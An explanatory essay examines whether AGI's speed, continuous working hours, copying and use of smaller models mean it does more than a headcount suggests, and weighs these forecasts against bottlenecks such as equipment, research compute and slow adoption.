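# How AI's speed, working time and adjustable model size affect comparisons with human workers

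## What the claimed advantages are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Forecasters estimating how much AGI would change the world often start by asking when we could run 10 billion AGIs. That number is somewhat larger than the human population, so it seems to mark the point at which AI systems would match humanity's total thinking power. Some researchers argue that this headcount understates how much the AI systems could do. An AI system may think faster than a person, and it doesn't need sleep or years of schooling. Its operator can also give easy tasks to a small, cheap model, whereas a person uses the same brain for every task.

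The claim appears in compact form in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which forecasts how long the world will take to get from AI with large economic effects to AI that can replace all human cognitive work. Davidson wrote it at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and he credits Carl Shulman, who has made calculations of his own on the subject, with many of the core ideas. His model can calculate the first year in which developers have trained AGI and the world has enough computing power to run any given number of copies. He likes 10 billion as an endpoint because it marks the time when the collective cognitive abilities of AIs "significantly exceed" those of humans. Footnote 17 of the report defends the word "significantly" with four advantages:

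- AGIs run faster in serial time, meaning that each one gets through a chain of successive steps sooner.
- A smaller share of AGIs is in education or retirement.
- AGIs spend a smaller share of their time on leisure or sleep.
- AGIs can use smaller models for easier tasks, where humans do every task with a brain of fixed size.

The footnote gives these as examples from a longer list, without figures. The forecast still relies on them to some extent. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson expects the efficiency of AI software to double within about a month of AGI's arrival. His main reason is the number of AGIs available for research, but he adds that they would need no leisure or sleep and might think much faster than people.

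### From one trained model to many instances

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A computer produces each token by performing a long series of arithmetic operations on the text so far, using the model's parameters, a very large set of stored numbers. Each operation is one FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs per second. Developers set the parameters through training, a computation done before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model is called inference, and each running copy is called an instance.

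Training an AI model costs far more than running a copy of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI computing, says developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while running one copy takes only a few dozen. Because every copy uses the results of the same training run, a developer can justify spending much more on that run than anyone could spend on educating a single person.

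The same asymmetry allows a very large number of AGIs to run at once, once AGI exists. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation by Davidson. Suppose training an AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months. Four months is about 10⁷ seconds, so the developer must own chips that do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If the developer uses a tenth of those chips to run AGIs after training ends, and each AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 100 million can run at once.

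Davidson calls these assumptions conservative, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. His best guess for the training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, which he says in the Open Philanthropy summary would allow around 10 trillion AGIs by the time training is complete. Both figures measure FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. The computing power needed to run an AGI is also uncertain, and forecasters often base their figures on estimates of the brain's computing power. In most runs of his model, the 10-billion milestone comes less than two years after the first AGI.

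### Number, hours and output per hour

A comparison between AI systems and people may concern the number of minds, the hours that they work, or what they produce in an hour. Multiplied together, these give the total:

total work = number of minds × hours worked by each × output per hour

Higher serial speed raises an AI instance's output per hour. Serial speed is how fast one instance completes steps that must be done in order. Throughput is the total work a set of chips does per second across all its instances, so a data centre running many slow instances can still have very high throughput.

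The two advantages that concern schooling, retirement, leisure and sleep increase the hours an AI instance can work relative to a person. Children, students and pensioners count towards the human population but work few or no hours, and people with jobs are not working for most of the week. Smaller models mainly affect how many instances can run. With routing, an operator sends each task to the smallest model likely to do it well enough, and the chips saved on easy tasks can run more instances.

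Comparing AI instances with people by headcount can greatly understate the difference in how much they work. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 50 have jobs and each works 40 hours a week, for a total of 2,000 hours. A hundred AI instances running day and night would supply 16,800 hours a week, or 8.4 times as many. A factor of 2 comes from the residents without jobs, and a factor of 4.2 from each instance running 168 hours a week instead of 40. If each instance also did twice as much per hour as a worker in the town, the instances would do nearly 17 times as much work.

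Whether a forecaster can multiply in this way depends on what one "AGI" means in the forecast. In calculating 100 million copies, Davidson assumes that each AGI is as productive per day as a human. An instance that worked around the clock at double speed would already count as several AGIs, so applying the 17-fold factor to the 100 million would count the same advantages twice. Similarly, chips that run one instance at double speed might instead have run two at normal speed, so a forecast with a fixed stock of chips cannot automatically include both the extra speed and the extra copies.

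Davidson prefers a different unit for total output, the number of remote human workers it would take to add the same value. If people and AI systems together make as much software progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 worker-equivalents. The unit works before AGI exists, when people and AI systems depend on each other and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. For AI activity alone, one worker-equivalent is the amount that produces as much as one full-time human worker doing the same tasks.

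Davidson's framework fits most naturally with AGI as a collection of specialised systems, each less general than a person, although he expects a single system that surpasses humans at nearly everything to follow very soon after. If AGI is such a collection, a "number of minds" such as 10 billion AGIs measures capacity, and there may not be 10 billion separate systems.

The total also doesn't measure economic effect. In Davidson's growth model, physical equipment is a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits output however much the others grow. If equipment and technology are held fixed in the model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world economic output only about fourfold. Davidson therefore reports AI's capabilities separately from its effects on the economy.

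### Earlier lists of digital advantages

Most of the footnote's content predates current language models. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. (An upload is a hypothetical copy of a human mind in software.) Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in *Superintelligence*, five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

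Sotala and Bostrom both discuss speed early on. Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than another would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. Bostrom compares neurons, which operate at a peak of about 200 Hz, with modern microprocessors, which run at about 2 GHz, or ten million times faster. That ratio is a poor measure of how fast an AI system thinks, because a single step of thought may take a vast number of processor operations. Bostrom argues more carefully that neurons are so slow that the brain can perform no more than about a hundred successive operations per second, so it has to do most of its work in parallel.

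Bostrom and Sotala also both claim advantages in working time. Bostrom writes that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay permanently after a few decades, and that microprocessors do neither. Sotala describes how even an uploaded human mind could escape fatigue. The operator saves a copy while the mind is rested and motivated, deletes the running version when it tires, and starts again from the saved one. An AGI might be built without boredom in the first place. Sotala also compares the two to three decades needed to bring up a person, which in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over the first 18 years, with copying a digital mind, which requires only access to the hardware.

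Of the claimed advantages, the ability to use smaller models for easier tasks has the least precedent in earlier work. The closest item in Bostrom's list is a remark that a machine might be able to reconfigure its hardware as its tasks changed, while much of the brain's architecture is fixed from birth.

In other respects the old lists go well beyond Davidson's, including the ability to edit one's own algorithms, to exchange memories and skills as files, and to cooperate without conflicts of interest between copies. Sotala called it an open question how far digital minds could realise these advantages, because copying needs enough hardware for the copies, and nearly everything else on his list, except hardware gains, needs minds that are easy to modify.

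Some more recent statements are much bolder. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep or eat, and copy themselves. This claim is about physical limits and doesn't give a speed for the first AGI, which a forecast of the 10-billion milestone would need.

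### Google DeepMind's table

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), has the fullest recent list of advantages. It examines how AI might develop from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The table below gives the paper's six advantages, with the closest item in Davidson's footnote added in the right-hand column.

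| Entry | What it means | Closest item in Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | AI takes in and produces information at high bandwidth; current models read several books in seconds | Serial speed, in part |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power speeds up reasoning, through faster successive steps or more parallel ones | Serial speed |
| Working memory and memorization | AI can hold and recall far more than a person | None |
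| Substrate independence | A system can move to another computer, possibly while it runs | None |
| Lossless replication | Operators can copy a system together with its memories, and start, halt and resume copies at need | Education, in part |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | What one instance learns can pass to the others | Education, in part |

The table has no entry for retirement, for leisure and sleep, or for smaller models, and it mentions schooling only by implication. These omissions do not necessarily mean that Genewein and colleagues disagree with Davidson, since they set out to list properties that grow as computers become more powerful. Freedom from sleep does not grow, because an instance that already runs all 168 hours of the week on today's chips cannot run more on future ones.

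A fixed advantage of this sort also matters less when effective compute is growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to replace each AI instance running today with more copies than there are people. These would be copies of today's systems, which may fall short of AGI. The 8.4-fold gain in hours from the invented town equals about eleven months of that growth.

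The group adds some disadvantages of digital intelligence. Analog computation could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it deals with the physical world. Neil Lawrence, whom the group cites, argues that humans benefit from communicating slowly. Because they can take in and give out so little information, they have to build deep internal models of the world and of one another, which a machine with a fast connection may never need to do. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human data seems to give AI models a grasp of human abstractions, though they are unsure that this is enough. If Lawrence is right, fast input and output, which the table lists as an advantage, also reduces the quality of thought, and comparing speeds and hours would not show this.

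Their AGI is also weaker than Davidson's. It matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while his matches a professional on nearly all of them, so 10 billion of theirs would be less capable than 10 billion of his.

### The condition behind the claim

All of these advantages depend on AI being able to do the work. In Davidson's terms, AI can "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and would take less than a year for organisations that prioritised them. Full automation also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Speed, working hours and adjustable model size help only with the computing power requirement.

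People disagree about whether any current system meets the first requirement. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Two months later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the models met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but they are a closer test of Davidson's condition than a benchmark score is.

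The argument has since moved on to superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which he said he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Other users objected that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's kind of example is relevant to Davidson's definition because its "cognitive tasks" include the thinking inside physical jobs, down to a plumber's choice of what to do from one second to the next, and even a hard proof covers only a small part of that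 range.

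## The case that one AI equals many workers

The case starts from working hours. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, put a price on them in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He asked what would follow if AI software used computation as efficiently as the human brain does and ran on computers as energy-efficient as the brain, which uses about 20 watts. He measured computing power in brain-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one human brain.

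Shulman considers an AI that works all 8,760 hours of the year. He values each hour at $100 because millions of people in the United States earn more than that, many of them managers, software engineers, lawyers or doctors.

8,760 hours × $100 an hour = $876,000 a year

An AI that earned $100 an hour around the clock would make $876,000 a year, which Shulman calls close to a million dollars. A person paid the same rate for 40 hours a week, 52 weeks a year, would make $208,000. The AI would therefore earn as much as 4.2 such people, entirely because it works more hours.

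He means the $100 as a lower bound. Every brain-equivalent could run the best software in the world, so he compares it with the most productive people rather than average ones. Some executives, financiers and new researchers at OpenAI earn over $1,000 an hour, and at $1,000 an hour a year of AI work would be worth nearly $8.8 million.

Shulman then estimates how many brain-equivalents the Earth could power. Capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents at 20 watts each. He values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person (about $44 billion without rounding). This is an upper limit based on available energy, and he gives no date for reaching it.

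The dollar figures value the labour at today's wages, which could be far more than anyone would pay once it became abundant. Shulman gives the example of arithmetic, which people with the job title "computer" used to do. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as those people did, but its value hasn't grown a billionfold, because extra arithmetic is of little use unless other things increase with it. Shulman expects AI that can replace people broadly to avoid this problem, because it would add every kind of cognitive work at once, much as a growing population does.

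### Forty workers per GPU

A year earlier, Shulman had given a much higher ratio in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that the world's chip factories could make tens of millions of advanced GPUs a year. If those GPUs ran software as efficient as a human, each might do the work of 40 or more of the people now developing AI and its chips. Ten million GPUs would then do the work of 400 million people, in a field that employed tens of thousands.

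Hours explain only part of the 40. Taking out the factor of 4.2 for round-the-clock work leaves about 9.5:

40 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 9.5

Shulman attributes the rest to quality, education and focus, without saying how much each contributes. The AI would match the very best people in the field, whose salaries are far above average. It would be trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Shulman thinks a person with a thousand years of experience with TensorFlow, a software library for building AI, would earn millions of dollars a year. The AI would also be as focused on its task as only the most motivated people are.

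Shulman's two calculations are closer than they first appear. If the existing workers earn $100 an hour, or $208,000 a year, forty of them earn about $8.3 million a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about $950 an hour, close to the $1,000 that Shulman says the highest-paid people earn. The 2023 figure therefore implies that an hour of AI work would be as valuable as an hour from someone at the top of the field.

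The 2024 interview also gives some support for a factor of 9.5. Shulman observes that wages roughly double as people go from some high school to a university degree, and roughly double again with a graduate degree. He doubts that a million years of education would raise wages 10,000-fold, but finds it plausible that it would raise them to 4, 8 or 16 times the pay of a typical graduate-degree holder.

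Wages are only a rough guide to what an AI could add. People who stay in education longer might have earned more anyway, so the pay gap may overstate the effect of schooling. The best workers are well paid partly because they are educated and focused, so a forecaster who multiplied separate factors for quality, education and focus would count some of the same advantage more than once. High pay can also reflect scarcity. An executive's hour may be worth $1,000 to a company that needs one executive, but a second identical executive would add much less.

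### Copying the best performer

An employer who needs 1,000 people has to hire people who vary in conscientiousness, intelligence and communication skills, because the best person can't fill every post. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of arguments about whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out that an AI developer can instead pick the best-performing system among those that need a given amount of computing power to run, and copy only that one.

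The size of this gain depends on how much workers differ in output. If seven members of a ten-person team complete one project a month each, two complete two each, and one completes five, the team completes 16. Ten copies of the best member would complete 50, about three times as many. In a job where everyone performs about equally well, copying the best worker would gain almost nothing.

An AI that worked continuously would also avoid handovers. Shulman gives the example of childcare. No single nanny can work around the clock, so parents who want constant care need a team, which loses some knowledge of the child at each change of shift. The same happens when a software project passes between three shifts of engineers. A single AI that worked all 168 hours of the week could keep its knowledge of the project throughout, an advantage that the factor of 4.2 leaves out.

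In their own cost estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu assume an AI only as productive as the average US worker, rather than a copy of the best workers. They assume it runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common best guess for the brain's computing rate. At 2023 prices, a year of computing at that rate cost about $15,000. A higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, raises the cost to $150,000. Both are well below the $876,000 that Shulman's AI would produce in a year, so a company would have good reason to keep such a system running day and night.

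The gap would probably shrink in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they ignore the effect of demand on chip prices. If a GPU could do the work of even one well-paid professional, buyers would quickly bid up its price. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that AI software can match the brain's efficiency, which nobody has yet shown.

### Ten or a hundred times as fast

Neither of Shulman's calculations includes faster thinking. Davidson has said elsewhere that, shortly after AGI, AI systems might think 10 or 100 times as fast as people. He expects AI to supply the equivalent of billions of top researchers in that period. Perhaps tens of millions of people work in research and development today, so he estimates that using even a tenth of the AI systems for research would multiply research effort by 10 or 100.

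Davidson then factors in the AIs' speed, the copying of the best researchers, and the AIs' willingness to work harder and on more useful problems. He concludes that the world would produce 100 times as many good new ideas each year, and that technology would develop at least 10 times faster. The 100-fold estimate is cautious given his inputs, because ten times the effort at ten times the speed already gives 100, before counting talent or focus.

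Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the same range in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Developers could run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". He adds that slow software or the physical world might limit that speed.

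Amodei assumes the speed as part of his definition and doesn't try to forecast it. In a footnote explaining the range, he writes that AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 500-word page, about 60 times as long. Amodei adds that larger models tend to be slower, that better chips tend to make models faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

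These speeds are for reading and writing text, so they are a better guide to how fast an AI can do some kinds of work than others. A lawyer searching 10,000 pages of documents spends most of the time reading. But a mathematician may spend a month on a proof that fills five pages, and an AI that writes a page in 20 seconds won't necessarily find the proof any sooner.

Amodei's later statements are less consistent. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the 10–100x definition word for word. A few paragraphs later, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, and says in one sentence both that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that this country could take ten cognitive actions for every one humans take. He doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. The following month, according to The News International's *AI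 to overtake human brainpower*, he told a summit in India that AI agents could "coordinate at superhuman speed", without giving a figure.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) warns that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer. This refers to how quickly developers improve their models, and a model can improve quickly while still taking just as long over each step.

Forecasters also can't simply multiply Davidson's or Amodei's range by Shulman's 40. Shulman's figure is for one GPU, so the earlier caution about a fixed stock of chips applies. Multiplying the two would be valid only if the extra speed came from software that needed less computation than a human brain.

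### Why research might gain most

Most people who make this case expect the largest gains in research, especially research on AI itself. Research produces ideas, which Erdil and Besiroglu note are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it. A better algorithm found by one AI instance can improve every other instance, whereas an hour of legal advice mainly helps one client.

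AI research also needs relatively little from outside the computer. Researchers write code, run experiments on chips and read the results on a screen. Davidson adds that researchers understand their own work best, so they should find it easiest to automate, and they don't need to look for customers first. The financial incentive is also strong, because doubling the output of an engineer paid $500,000 a year is worth far more than doubling that of a typical worker.

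Shulman expects software research to accelerate before chip research, because improved AI software can run immediately on every GPU already in use, while an improved chip design benefits only chips made afterwards.

Shulman also has some historical evidence that extra researchers would speed up progress. In one study he described to Patel, computing power per dollar rose a millionfold while the research effort needed to sustain progress grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for just over four doublings of labour. If AI did the research, each doubling of computing power would also roughly double the workforce, a far larger increase than the next doubling would require. Shulman thinks the ratio has fallen somewhat since then, and he accepts that any other input the work needs could become a bottleneck.

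This acceleration could begin long before one GPU equals 40 workers. Early systems may have the opposite ratio. Shulman imagines thousands of weaker AIs together replacing one person, for instance by each attempting a problem and then voting on the answer. He suggests that if AI raised researchers' productivity by 50 to 100%, better software might double the value of existing chips in four months instead of eight.

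According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. This shows that AI can do a large part of the work, but not how many workers it equals. Someone still has to decide what to build and whether the code is good, and a company may write more code once it is easier to produce.

Amodei makes a related argument about biology. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this to suggest that talent is the scarce input. His example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which is based on a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make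 such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. Even with millions of instances thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as people, he expects biology to speed up by a factor near 10.

### What would have to be true

The full 40-to-1 ratio, and the higher speeds that Davidson and Amodei suggest, depend on several assumptions that people could test as AI systems improve:

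- One GPU can support a skilled professional's work. Epoch AI's figure of a few dozen GPUs for one copy of a leading model doesn't settle this, since a single copy can serve many users at once. A fair test would measure how much finished work each GPU supports in a day.
- The AI has no serious weaknesses. Shulman makes this a condition of his estimate. An employer could give the AI a whole job for several months, then count the hours that people spent supervising it and repairing its mistakes.
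- It learns new things from as few examples as a person does. Developers could give an AI and a group of professionals a tool released after the AI's training ended, and compare how much practice each needs to use it well.
- The extra hours are as useful as the first 40. This fails if the AI spends its nights waiting for instructions or doing work that nobody would have paid for.
- Additional copies keep adding value. If a laboratory doubles the number of AI researchers on a problem and gets only 10% more results, multiplying by the number of copies will badly overstate their worth. Identical copies may be especially prone to this, because they are likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.
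- Fast reading and writing lead to fast results. The relevant measure is the time from setting a task to receiving work that the customer accepts, compared with the time a competent person takes.

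## The case that other limits matter more

Someone could accept all of Shulman's figures and still expect AGI to have modest effects, because most work needs things that thinking doesn't supply. A building firm with a thousand tireless architects can't put up houses faster than its bricks, cranes and permits allow. Higher speed, longer hours and smaller models all add cognitive labour, but other inputs may then run short.

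### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe this problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, L is cognitive labour, and K is everything else, such as machines, materials and energy. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour relative to K. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other. If r is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of K, but if r is below zero, a shortage of K limits output however much labour there is.

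Suppose that a = 0.5, r = −0.5, and L and K both start at 1. Output is then also 1. Raising L to the power −0.5 means dividing 1 by the square root of L, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. What remains is:

Y = [0.5 × 1]^(1/−0.5) = 0.5^(−2) = 4

Adding labour can raise output to at most four times its original level, and most of the gain comes early. In the hypothetical town where AI instances supplied 8.4 times as many hours as the residents, output would rise to 2.2 times its original level. Doubling the speed of every instance would raise it only to 2.6 times.

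The ceiling depends heavily on r. The table shows output for three values of r, with a = 0.5 and K = 1.

| Cognitive labour (L) | r = −0.25 | r = −0.5 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Davidson's growth model also has a ceiling of about four, as long as equipment and technology stay fixed. He may have used different values from those in the example, since a = 0.75 and r = −1 also give a ceiling of four. He notes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that going from 100 billion AGIs to 1 trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two. Yet he believes that sufficiently advanced AI would dramatically accelerate economic growth. The two views are compatible because the ceiling rises in proportion to K, so doubling the world's equipment would raise the ceiling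 in the example from four to eight.

A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that K will grow slowly. For the economy as a whole, the obvious reason is that factories, power stations and houses take time to build. The sceptic's case seems weakest for AI research, because it needs so little from outside the computer.

### Experiments in AI research

AI systems that do research still need computing power to test their ideas. They usually test a new training method by training models with it, and a promising result on a small model may not hold for a large one. The chips running these AI researchers also can't be used for experiments at the same time.

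If experiments are the scarce input, that scarcity could prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. In this hypothetical feedback loop, AI systems improve AI software, the better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software even faster. Shulman's 40 workers per GPU would get much less done if they spent most of their time waiting for other GPUs to run their experiments.

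Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research. They applied the formula above, with L as the researchers' labour and K as the computing power for research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

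Whitfill and Wu use the fact that computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. If a company can easily replace labour with computing power, it should respond by using much more computing power per employee. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. The exponent r equals (σ − 1)/σ, so it is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1.

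Two versions of the model give opposite answers. If K is raw computing power, σ is 2.58, which makes r about 0.6. Labour can then replace computing power fairly easily, and research has no ceiling. In the other version, K is the number of experiments that a company can afford at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became cheaper. Here σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

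An intelligence explosion is much more plausible if σ is above 1 than if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu assume that progress depends on research effort and on how good the algorithms already are. If σ is above 1, better algorithms keep adding useful AI researchers, and progress can keep accelerating as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling. Progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion on its own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

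Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction were constant. But the assumption also holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the experiments-based estimate badly wrong.

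The more optimistic estimate also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate them another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling on research effort. With equal weights on labour and computing power, however, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's level, so it would matter little for the first few years after AGI.

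### Can better thinking save experiments?

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer or smaller experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and many colleagues, including Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions.

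Whitfill and Wu's model includes the possibility of learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A one-off improvement of this kind would only raise the limit. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, so that the number of useful experiments grew along with the workforce.

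Some evidence suggests that a laboratory that tested ideas only on small models would miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improve about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The paper also suggests that this gap may exist because companies expected to have ever more computing power and so looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for, and find, methods that work well at small scale.

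Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper with seven others, and it describes the pair's earlier estimates as inconclusive. The group instead examines how much each improvement in AI has to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

On past data, a one-point gain in the index takes roughly 15% better algorithms, and a 1% increase in research effort produces about 1% better algorithms. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to keep progress from slowing. To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero. A fourfold gain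 over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration. They think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, although they expect the benefit per point to be rising.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Cunningham and colleagues get 15% by assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else in their formula changed. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

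The companies could provide better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey might not be precise enough to show whether output has a ceiling. In the formula with a = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises output by 37% if r is −0.5, by 41% as r approaches zero, and by 46% if r is 0.5. Few managers could tell these increases apart, but if r is −0.5, adding labour alone can never raise output beyond four times its starting level, while in the other two cases there is no limit. Historical data has the same problem, because the ceiling only becomes obvious after labour has grown many times faster than everything else. An experiment that gave one team a hundred times its usual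 AI labour would be much more informative than one that gave it double.

Theorists have not resolved the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck, but leaves it out of its model and limits its analysis to when AI can replace researchers' labour.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a separate argument for expecting AI's effects to be slow. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. They expect AI to bring profound changes too, but doubt that greater capability will make those changes arrive quickly.

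*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that human limitations matter less in most real-world cognitive tasks than they do in chess. A chess program wins by examining far more positions than a person can. Forecasting an election requires much less calculation, and much of the remaining error comes from events that nobody could predict. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, especially teams using simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

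The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has misunderstood what they mean by human ability. A prehistoric hunter couldn't have forecast an election, but modern forecasters can because they have polls, training and computers. As AI improves, they argue, people will use it too, so the human side of the comparison will also improve.

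This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that trained people are already close to the best possible forecast. Showing that would take a long series of contests between AI systems and expert teams. The argument is also about the quality of the work, and it mostly doesn't address the claims about speed and number of copies. An AI that was only as good as a team of experts would still be much more useful than the team if it answered in a minute and could run as thousands of copies.

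Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument, about adoption, also applies to speed and number. A company doesn't benefit from an AI system until its staff have learned to use it, and the company may need to reorganise before it benefits much. Laws and professional rules may have to change as well. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the cost of the delay is obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were no longer holding it back, because earlier software had already made them fast.

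On this view, forecasters measure L in the production formula wrongly. Ten billion AGIs add to L only to the extent that organisations give them work and use the results, so counting how many AGIs the chips could run may greatly overestimate L.

Figures on use give the argument some support. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But these figures describe AI systems that need a lot of human help. They may be a poor guide to AGI, which could itself do much of the work of reorganising a company.

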